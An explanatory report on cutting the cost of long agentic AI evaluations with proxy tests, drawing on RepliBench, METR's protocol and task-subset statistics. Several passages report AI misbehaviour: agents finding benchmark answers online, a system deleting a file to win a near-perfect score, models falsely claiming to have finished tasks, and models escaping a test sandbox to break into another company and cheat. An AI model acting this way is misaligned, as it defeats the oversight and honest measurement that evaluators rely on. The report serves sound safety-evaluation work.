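# Replacing Long, Costly AI Agent Evaluations with Cheaper Proxy Tests

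## Why long agent tests are replaced by cheaper ones

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and is scored on what it has achieved by the end. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), developers and outside researchers run such tests to compare models, assess capabilities and inform deployment decisions. One attempt at one task usually takes minutes or hours but has taken as long as 19 days, and evaluating a single model can cost thousands of dollars. Evaluators therefore look for a cheaper test, called a *proxy*, whose result can stand in for that of the costly test, called the *target evaluation*.

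### One task, from start to score

One example is *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 programming problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each problem pairs a real fault report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, with the code change that fixed the fault. One report, listed among the sample tasks in Steel's *SWE-bench Verified*, is titled "Subclassed SkyCoord gives misleading attribute access message". SkyCoord is the part of an astronomy library that stores positions in the sky, and programmers who built on it got an error message that led them to look in the wrong place.

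The model receives this report and a copy of the project from just before the human developers merged their fix, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The model can then search the code, edit files, run the program and read any errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of automatic tests that determine whether the model's changed version succeeds. One set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The other passed before the change and must still pass, which catches damage elsewhere in the project.

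A language model on its own only produces text. Other software, called the *scaffold*, has to turn that text into commands, execute them, feed back the output and keep a record of what has happened so far. Researchers also call the scaffold a "harness" or, confusingly, an "agent". Hardy and colleagues use "system" for a model and scaffold together. A *run*, or "rollout" in many papers, is one attempt at one task. An *end-to-end run* starts at the beginning of the task and gets no help. The *pass rate* is the average result over all the tasks. With m tasks, it equals (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) / m, where each x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the evaluator makes several runs per task, each x is the share of those runs that succeeded.

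A pass rate gives little idea of how hard the work was, so evaluators often add a *human baseline*, the measured time or success of skilled people on the same task. SWE-bench has only estimates of how long people would take. In 2024 OpenAI paid professional developers to screen the problems and released 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that the annotators judged 196 of these to be fixes of under 15 minutes, and only 45 to need more than an hour. METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do unaided, times people directly. One task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares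 the baseline to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the newest models. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it because they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The benchmark is still useful for this report because its construction is easy to follow and evaluators have published what it costs to run.

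### Where the money and time go

For one system, the cost of an evaluation is roughly

C = F + m × r × (a + e + g)

where m is the number of tasks, r the number of runs per task, a the price of the model calls in one run, e the price of the environment the model works in, and g the price of grading. F covers one-off expenses such as engineering work and human baselines.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of what agent evaluations cost. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), which took 21,730 runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the total cost at roughly $40,000, which covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run per task for each pairing of model and scaffold. Evaluating one system on the leaderboard's 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost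 a median of $163. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, a 400-fold difference. The leaderboard used only a tenth of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and at the median of $3.26 per task, the full set would cost about $1,630 per system.

Model calls are the most visible cost of a long agent test. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and at each step a typical scaffold sends the model the whole record so far. If every step adds s tokens to the record, a run of n steps sends about s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the charge, unless the provider discounts repeated text or the scaffold shortens the record. A question that the model answers in one reply involves no such repetition. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a SWE-bench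 Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while an item costs less than two cents in 16 of the 19 non-agentic benchmarks it lists.

Newer models are still expensive to test. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, the model calls for 300 tasks cost from $166 with GPT 6.1 Sol to about $800 with Claude Opus 4.7, each in a different scaffold. On the long research tasks of *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the mean cost per task ranged from $3.9 for the cheapest model to $89.9 for the most expensive. Tasks in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, can cost even more. One run took the 19 days mentioned above and cost $2,600. Another took 14 hours and cost $251, on a job that Epoch AI thinks would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Although $251 is cheap for that much work, it is expensive for a single test task,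 since many programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

The choice of scaffold also affects cost. On Online Mind2Web, another web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in another, but the two systems' accuracy differed by two percentage points. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark after estimating the cost at $20,000.

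The test environment can cost as much as the model. Each software task needs its own sealed-off computer with the right software versions, and a machine-learning task needs graphics processors (GPUs) as well. One pass through MLE-Bench, which consists of 75 data-science competitions at 24 hours each, takes 1,800 GPU-hours, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Setting up a benchmark could also take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it. Running the tasks one after another could take weeks. Their software cut this to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of rented machines, though this required what they call a significant engineering project.

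The evaluator also has to repeat the runs, because a system that solves a task half the time will pass or fail a single run by luck. Even eight runs leave a standard error of about 18 percentage points on that one task, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18. Averaging over many tasks shrinks the error, but every repeat adds to the variable cost. Kwa and colleagues ran each system eight times per task. If the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had done the same, its $40,000 cost would have risen to about $320,000. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each and allows up to seven days per attempt, so testing one model could take as much as 630 days if the attempts ran one after another.

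Human baselines take many hours of skilled work. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and a task's time rating is based on the successful attempts. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said the baselines cost over $150,000, in addition to spending on infrastructure and payments to people who wrote tasks. Most of the longest tasks still lack human baselines. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection, it had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

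Grading costs vary more than any other expense. Automatic tests cost next to nothing, and in *WebArena-Pro* a language model judged 300 tasks for under $4. But PaperBench, where a system must reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, cost about $8,000 in model calls and another $1,320 for a small model to grade the results. A stronger judge would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice the cost of the model calls. In *Infrathon* (2026), whose tasks involve speeding up the software that serves AI models, 150 runs used 11,376 GPU-hours, nearly 60% of which went to the judging environment, whose processors stayed reserved throughout. Human experts are scarcer than processors. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed code by hand, and METR had them review only half of the human-written reference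 fixes to save time.

### Four ways to cut the bill

An evaluator can run fewer of the target evaluation's tasks, which lowers m without changing the remaining runs. They can also split a long task into stages, so that a run starts partway through and ends sooner. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), for instance, software replays recorded actions up to a chosen point, and the evaluator pays only for model calls after that. Another option is to replace agent runs entirely with single-turn questions and use a statistical model to predict the score from the answers. Finally, an evaluator can run only the shorter tasks and use the decline in success as tasks get longer to extrapolate to the long ones.

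These methods are easy to combine. They differ considerably in how closely the cheaper test resembles the work it is meant to measure. A smaller set of full-length tasks still consists of that work, while exam questions include none of it.

### From a risk to a cheap number

When the purpose is safety, the target evaluation is already a stand-in for something else. The full chain has four links:

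**risk → capability → operational task → proxy**

Suppose the risk is that criminals use an AI system to break into company networks. A *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about, might show that the system needs the capability to find and exploit a weakness without expert help. The operational task could be to take control of a prepared test network, with instructions and a rule for what counts as success. The proxy could be a hundred short questions about vulnerable code.

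Each link requires a separate inference. The threat model must describe a way the harm could really happen. The harm must depend on the capability the evaluator picked, or criminals will find a way to cause it without that capability. Success and failure on the task must track the capability, and results on the proxy must track results on the task. The whole chain can be unreliable even when each inference is fairly good. For example, if each had a hypothetical 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

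In practice, an agent's result on a task doesn't always show whether it has the capability the task is meant to test. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of their runs and found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, in which agents had found the benchmark's answers online, so those successes were weak evidence of research skill. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks they examined, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so some of those failures may be weak evidence of a lack of skill. On another benchmark, the original version of τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline customer-service tasks.

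Even a good proxy cannot correct a flaw in the evaluation it predicts. If systems can raise their scores on the target evaluation by looking up answers, a proxy that predicts those scores perfectly will predict the inflated scores too. Most research on proxies examines only how well they predict the target evaluation, so its results are only as useful for safety as the target evaluation itself.

### What the result is for

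How closely a proxy must follow its target depends on what someone will do with the result. There are four main uses.

*Screening* means deciding which systems should get the full evaluation. In Flash-HELM, a procedure for testing language models, every model takes the cheap tests, and only the top candidates go on to the expensive ones. A false alarm, where a weak system passes the screen, wastes one full evaluation. A miss, where a strong system is screened out, is worse because that system never gets its full test and nobody discovers the mistake.

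Ndzomga argues that most practical uses only require *ranking*, or putting systems in order, because someone choosing a model or a scaffold only wants to know which is better. The evaluator still has to decide what to rank, since a ranking of complete systems may not match a ranking of the models inside them. On Online Mind2Web, for example, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in the other.

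*Estimating a level* means predicting the actual score on the target evaluation, say 60%. This is harder than ranking. A proxy that scores every system exactly 20 points too low still ranks them all correctly but gets every level wrong.

*Judging a danger threshold* means deciding whether a system has reached the level at which its developer must take extra precautions. Kwa and colleagues observe that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate on the target evaluation. A system that would pass 60% of that evaluation would score only 40% on the proxy that runs 20 points low. The developer would then release the system without the safeguards its own policy requires, even though the proxy had ranked every system correctly.

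## Going from a risk to a task that can be run

Before making an evaluation cheaper, an evaluator has to get it right. In safety work this means starting from a possible harm and ending with a task that software can set up, run and score. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the threat model, including who or what would cause the harm.
2. List the steps that lead to the harm.
3. Find the step that most limits it.
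4. Write a task that a system cannot complete unless it can do that step.
5. Fix the success rule before running anything.
6. Record what the task leaves out.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, which designs safety evaluations, begins even earlier, with the decision that depends on the result. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. If the official is only worried about developers who already work there, there is little point in testing whether the system can help with programming or knowledge of the infrastructure, because they already have both. They may have no experience of attacking computers, though, so Gekker and colleagues test for help with moving from one machine to others on the internal network. They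 set the danger threshold at code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts. An official worried about outsiders would also need other tests, such as how well the system researches a target from public sources.

It is difficult to write a task that requires the chosen ability. Suppose a task is meant to test whether a system can discover unknown weaknesses in software, and the system has to exploit one to reach a hidden piece of text. The model may instead reproduce a solution from its training data or find one online, as agents did on AssistantBench. Cutting off the internet prevents the search but makes the task less like the real threat, because real attackers have internet access. Other tasks barely involve the ability. For example, researchers have measured hacking skill with challenges from CSAW, a long-running security competition, but one of these challenges amounts to finding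 a path through a maze.

The threshold needs as much care as the task. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that experts can measure conveniently, that has a reasoned link to the threat, and that leaves little room for argument once the results are in. Disagreement does much less damage during design than after everyone has seen the scores.

### Autonomous replication as an example

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can spread across the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a benchmark for this ability. According to its paper *RepliBench* (2025), the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a particularly bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and might be hard to reverse.

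AISI listed the steps by adapting fault tree analysis, in which engineers write a possible machine failure at the top of a diagram and work down through everything that would have to happen for it to occur. AISI put successful replication at the top and identified four capabilities it requires. A system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while evading human control.

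AISI then kept dividing each capability until the pieces were small enough to test. This produced 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks, or 86 tasks according to a diagram caption in the same post. One task is to open an account with a cloud provider, with AISI simulating the email and text-message checks. A harder one tests whether an agent can set up copies of itself across a network of machines, and whether a copy can then do the same.

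The best of the seven models that AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These are pass@10 scores, which count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%, so a model can get a good score on a task it fails most of the time. Such a lenient rule makes sense when one success is enough to cause harm. In an example evaluation protocol from March 2024, METR preferred to average over all runs. Most of its tasks were routine ones that a system would have to do reliably to gather resources, and a system that succeeded at each of them a tenth of the time would hardly ever complete dozens in a row. METR also pointed out that at-least-once rules give noisy results and let people rerun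 a test until they like the outcome.

The results suggested to AISI which steps were limiting. Models did well on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as renting machines from a cloud provider or handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at AISI's version of the identity check that financial firms run on new customers, and struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch or to get past more realistic protections on model weights. AISI expected models to improve substantially on the identity check because image generators had improved since its tests. An evaluator who had relied on that check alone to rule out replication might soon have needed another test.

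Some failures didn't reflect a lack of ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and still struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. These success rates cover fewer evaluations than the pass@10 results, so the two are not directly comparable. They are also about a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

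AISI acknowledges that it tested the parts of replication separately and in simplified form, while a real system would have to carry out several in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. AISI claims only that, if its breakdown of the problem is right, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate.

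### When a failure rules out danger

This kind of claim depends on a condition that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states for dangerous-capability tests in general. Failing a test shows that a system can't do the dangerous task only if any system that can do the task can also pass the test. The inference fails if there is any way to do the task without the skill that the test measures.

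Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this condition to the operational task, which they call a proxy because it stands in for the harm. If an evaluator then replaces the operational task with a cheaper test, the condition must also hold between that test and the task. For example, if the cheaper test is a set of exam questions, any system that can do the task should also be able to answer the questions.

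RepliBench shows where the condition is easier or harder to meet. AISI's four main capabilities are all required, so a system that entirely lacks one of them can't replicate. But a model can get money in several ways. One that can't pass an identity check will have trouble opening a bank account. Yet the models AISI tested were good at handling cryptocurrency and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. To rule out "obtaining resources", an evaluator would have to show that the model fails at every alternative, including any that nobody has thought of.

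A test can still be useful if necessity only mostly holds. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a system has the dangerous capability after it fails:

P(D | fail) = P(fail | D) × P(D) / [P(fail | D) × P(D) + P(fail | not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has the capability, and that 80% of systems without it would fail the test. If 5% of capable systems would also fail, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 20% to about 1.5%. If half of capable systems would fail because they rely on some other route, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 14%.

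For a test to demonstrate a capability, passing must instead be *sufficient*, so that T implies D. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, though they could still cross it by boat. But swimming a length is very little evidence that someone could swim the Channel.

Ruling out a capability and demonstrating one call for different tasks. To rule one out, the evaluator should make the task as easy as possible while still requiring the necessary skill, and provide good tools, a generous budget and plenty of attempts. A system that still fails is unlikely to manage the real task by that route. To demonstrate a capability, the evaluator should make the task realistic, give no help and close off shortcuts. Gekker and colleagues recommend identifying every output that would pass and checking that none is easier to produce than the intended solution. They cite a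 debugging task that compared a system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score.

Using one task for both purposes usually makes it worse for at least one of them. Added realism makes a success more convincing, but it also gives a system more reasons to fail that have nothing to do with the capability being tested, such as a confusing website.

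In a rule-out test, the evaluator must also get the model to perform as well as it can. METR's standard is that another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. If a developer's own team spends a month trying and makes little progress, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make large gains without a large effort, though it notes that the team may have missed a simple trick.

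### Can anyone justify the condition for autonomous systems?

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify necessity when the danger is human misuse. The evaluators would need to understand the routes to harm as well as the criminals do, which takes expertise but is possible. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify necessity when the AI system itself is the threat, because it may notice routes that humans miss and may succeed in "inhuman ways that don't require competence at the proxy tasks".

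Tests meant to give early warning about future models rest on even more assumptions. The evaluator looks for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one. The evaluator must assume that a model can't have the precursor without passing the test, that it can't have the dangerous ability without the precursor, and that enough time and training separate the two abilities for someone to notice the precursor and stop development. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify the last two assumptions rigorously. They think regulators should halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions, but they would still run the tests for the information they provide.

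METR's example protocol, from earlier the same year, contains the best answer to this doubt. METR conceded that a system could be very dangerous and still do badly on its tasks, for instance if it was extraordinarily persuasive but not very good at using computers. But it chose to measure general autonomy because it thought the first dangerous autonomous models would probably be quite general, at least across computer tasks that mainly involve language. If METR is right, no single task has to be necessary, as long as a system capable of catastrophe would do well on most of a broad set.

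This relies on an assumption about how AI will develop, and there is some reason to accept it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A model is therefore less likely to become dangerous on its own while it is still poor at software. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose danger lies in persuasion, and METR says that other tests have to cover such cases.

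In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident shows that AI systems can find routes their evaluators failed to block, as Barnett and Thiergart feared. But it is weak evidence for their more specific worry, that a system could fail the tests and still be dangerous. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved from system to system, which are skills that ordinary hacking tests already try to measure.

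### METR's example protocol

METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A developer running ten $2 million evaluations a year would spend $20 million, and METR thought spending much more than this could become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. METR also wanted developers to be able to commit to the protocol in advance, so it aimed for rules that an outside evaluator can check and that depend as little as possible on the judgement of a few insiders.

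The measure also had to be continuous and evenly spaced, so that developers could see how much margin they had left and try to forecast when they would use it up. A single alarm set at one level would not show how close the previous model had come to triggering it.

METR built this measure by sorting its tasks into seven levels according to how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. If s₀ to s₆ are a model's average success rates on the levels, its total is L = s₀ + s₁ + … + s₆, which METR converts into a horizon in hours:

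H = 4ᴸ / 60

One of METR's examples is a model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4, and zero above that. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding 1 to the total multiplies the horizon by four, whichever levels improve.

A single number can hide an unusual pattern of results, however. In another of METR's examples, a model has a horizon of 2.8 hours even though it fails 30% of the tasks that take several minutes, because it completes 20% of the month-long ones. Given that pattern, METR would assume that the score is misleading. The top two levels of the scale also have only one or two tasks each.

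METR didn't feel able to defend a full set of danger thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" bound: a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold. A model that completes every task in levels 0 to 2 and none that are longer has a horizon of 64 minutes, just above the bound. Leading models have almost certainly exceeded it. By mid-2025, AISI found that the most advanced models succeeded over 40% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour.

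METR expected that if a model reached a threshold of concern, the right response would often be to pause and build better tests. It also noted that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wanted.

The protocol's breadth also has a drawback. METR admits in the accompanying guide, *Resources*, that its tasks are "not that closely tied to particular threat models". A model that fails to copy itself to another machine has failed at an identifiable step towards replication, but it is much less clear which harm is prevented when a model fails to find duplicate transactions in payment data, one of METR's week-long tasks. METR also called its evaluations relatively expensive and hoped for cheaper approximations with "an approximately known relationship to the full evaluations", so that developers could keep the full version for the highest-stakes decisions.

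METR still uses a horizon but now calculates it as the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, so its current figure isn't directly comparable with H. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AI capability on METR's software tasks has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024.

### Three kinds of assessment

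Developers don't put every model through the most demanding test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in how much the evaluator has to assume.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one its developer has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that its biological risk is acceptable too. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. The developer doesn't have to identify the steps that lead to harm, but the benchmarks must track the danger and the earlier judgement must have been right. The Forum warns that the inference becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful increase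 in risk. A model that can do something new, such as operate a computer, may need separate tests even if its benchmark scores are lower.

A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a specific ability that experts think an attacker needs to cause the harm. It takes a few days to a couple of weeks and depends directly on the necessity condition. The Forum uses the task of thinking up new biological threats to show how this can go wrong. A model that is bad at this task could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

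Gekker and colleagues recommend covering each critical capability with several overlapping tests, because a capable model may fail one over a hidden assumption about how to solve it. They leave open how many similar tasks a model has to fail before an evaluator can conclude that it would fail the rest.

A *threat simulation assessment* runs a large part of the scenario from end to end, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess the bottleneck. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI cautions that its results don't show how these models would perform against defended company systems. To assess human misuse, developers can compare novices with and without access to the model. Such studies are so expensive that the Forum suggests running some periodically instead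 of for every new model. A reassuring result may also mean the study was too small to detect an effect.

The Forum presents these as a rough sequence. A developer starts by comparing models, tests for bottlenecks if the comparison is not reassuring, and runs a simulation if no bottleneck remains. Simulations can also improve the cheaper tests by showing what score on a bottleneck test corresponds to success in a realistic setting. Without simulations, a developer has to set that score by expert judgement or by comparison with human experts.

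### What to write down before making anything cheaper

CSIS lists several things that a dangerous-capability evaluation should establish, among them the actor's existing resources and the physical constraints that would remain. An evaluator who plans to replace the evaluation with a cheaper one should record these and a few more:

1. The decision that depends on the result, and who will make it.
2. The harmful outcome, and the point at which it counts as having happened.
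3. The actor, and the skills, money and access it already has.
4. The steps to the harm, marked to show which are all required and which are alternatives.
5. The step under test, with the evidence that it limits this actor today.
6. What a failure would rule out, and every known route around the tested step.
7. What a success would show, and any easier way to get the same score.
8. The success rule, the number of attempts, and the tools and budget the system gets.
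9. What the test simulates, simplifies or omits, including human help and physical obstacles.
10. The changes that would make the test out of date, such as a new tool that removes the bottleneck.

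## Running fewer full-length tasks

Running only some of the target evaluation's tasks avoids the need to show that a different kind of test measures the same ability. The evaluator still has to choose which tasks to keep, and a bad choice can change which system ranks first.

### What a single task reveals

If ten systems all pass a task, or all fail it, running it costs money but doesn't help rank them. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models originally used for exams, measures how useful each task is for ranking.

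The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale. The chance that the system passes the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and if it is three units higher, 95%. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a table of past results.

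A run is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of passing. In the Rasch model, the slope of that relationship is p(1 − p). The result also depends on luck, with a variance that is also p(1 − p). The *information* in one run is the squared slope divided by the variance:

I = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

A task gives the most information about a system's ability when the system has a 50% chance of passing it. If p is the chance of passing, the information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.02 at p = 0.98. Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 / √(total information). Running 25 tasks that the system has a 50% chance of passing gives a standard error of 0.4. Reaching the same precision takes about 320 tasks if the chance of passing each one is 98% or 2%.

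The value of p depends on both the system and the task. An evaluator who has to choose tasks before testing a new system doesn't know its p for each task, so they use the share of earlier systems that passed. This works if the new system is about as capable as the earlier ones. If it is three units better, a task that half of them passed gives less than a fifth as much information as it did for them.

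### Ways to choose the tasks

*Random selection* gives every task the same chance. It needs no earlier results, and the average score on the sample is neither too high nor too low in the long run. If a system would pass a share y of all m tasks and the evaluator runs k of them, the standard error is

√[ y(1 − y)/k × (m − k)/(m − 1) ]

If a system scores 50% on all 50 tasks, its score on a random sample of 20 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This error affects rankings less if every system runs the same sample, because an easy sample raises all the scores.

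*Stratified selection* sorts the tasks by past pass rate and samples from every level of difficulty, so the sample isn't unusually easy or hard. *Greedy selection* repeatedly adds the task that most improves a prediction of past systems' full scores. With hundreds of tasks and only a few dozen systems, some tasks will match past scores by coincidence and then fail to predict new systems' scores. A *mid-range filter* keeps every task whose past pass rate falls in a band around 50%.

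Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, use a rule based on *energy distance*. They describe each task by the scores that past agents got on it, so two tasks are close together if the same agents do well on both. Apart from a scaling factor, they look for the subset that minimises

E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between a chosen task and any task in the benchmark, B is the average distance between chosen tasks, and C is the average distance between tasks in the whole benchmark. A small A means that the chosen tasks resemble the rest, and a large B means that they don't duplicate each other. C is the same for every subset.

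They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, by choosing tasks based on eight agents' results and then predicting a ninth agent's score. With 32 tasks, energy distance had an average error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for stratified selection, about 6 for random selection and 8.1 for a method based on IRT. The IRT method had only eight agents to learn from, which may explain its poor result.

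Aggarwal and colleagues then looked for the smallest subset of tasks that keeps agents in nearly the same order as the full set. They measured this with Spearman's *rank correlation* (ρ), which is 1 if two tests put the agents in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They required a ρ of at least 0.95 for agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks. On OSWorld, 50 of the 295 tasks were enough, and these took up only 15% of the recorded running time. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, they needed 52 of 63 tasks, which saves very little. The average error at 50 OSWorld tasks was 2.2 points, but 4.4 at 49 tasks and 4.2 at 51, so an evaluator should expect an error closer to 4.

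### Keeping the tasks that about half of systems pass

Ndzomga ran the broadest test of these rules on agents, apart from energy distance. It covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The main proposal was a filter that keeps tasks with past pass rates of 30% to 70%. Every other rule got the same number of tasks as the filter. To check that each rule worked for new systems, Ndzomga chose the tasks without using the results of:

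1. one system at a time, compared only with others that use the same scaffold
2. one system at a time, whatever its scaffold
3. a random fifth of the systems
4. all the systems that use one particular scaffold
5. each newly submitted system, using only the systems submitted before it.

The table gives the rank correlation between the reduced and full benchmarks, averaged over these tests. For random selection, it also gives the worst result from 100 draws per test.

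| Benchmark | Tasks kept by the filter | Filter, mean | Random, mean | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software faults) | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
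| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Outside SciCode, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Its mean rank correlation was 0.94 and its lowest was 0.87, while random selection fell as low as 0.54 and greedy selection to 0.56. But the worst cases exaggerate the filter's advantage over random selection, because the filter produces only one subset each time, while random selection had 100 draws and so was more likely to produce a very low correlation. The averages are a fairer comparison. They differ by less than 0.02 on four of the benchmarks, but the filter's average is more than 0.1 higher on CORE-Bench Hard and Online Mind2Web.

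Most of the benefit comes from dropping the hardest tasks. When Ndzomga kept only the easiest tasks, the mean rank correlation across all benchmarks was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the filter. Keeping only the hardest gave 0.64, because tasks that nearly every system fails can't show which systems are better. On half the benchmarks, the easiest tasks were nearly the same as those the filter kept.

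SciCode is too hard for the filter to work. Only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%, which is too few to rank two dozen systems reliably.

### Ranks hold up better than scores

A score on the filtered tasks is not an estimate of the full benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark has 10 easy tasks, 20 mid-range ones and 20 hard ones, and the filter keeps only the mid-range ones. A system that passes all the easy tasks, 12 of the mid-range ones and none of the hard ones scores 60% on the filtered set but 44% on the whole benchmark.

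Ndzomga tried to correct for this by fitting a weighted sum of the selected tasks' results to past systems' full scores. He measured success by R², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average score for every system. With the best selection rule for each benchmark, the mean R² was 0.90 when one system was new, 0.65 when the scaffold was new, and 0.54 when a random fifth of the systems were new. The rank correlations fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.92 and 0.90. On Online Mind2Web with a new scaffold, R² was below zero even though the rank correlation was above 0.90.

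To see how this can happen, suppose that the full score y is related to the subset score x by

y ≈ αx + β

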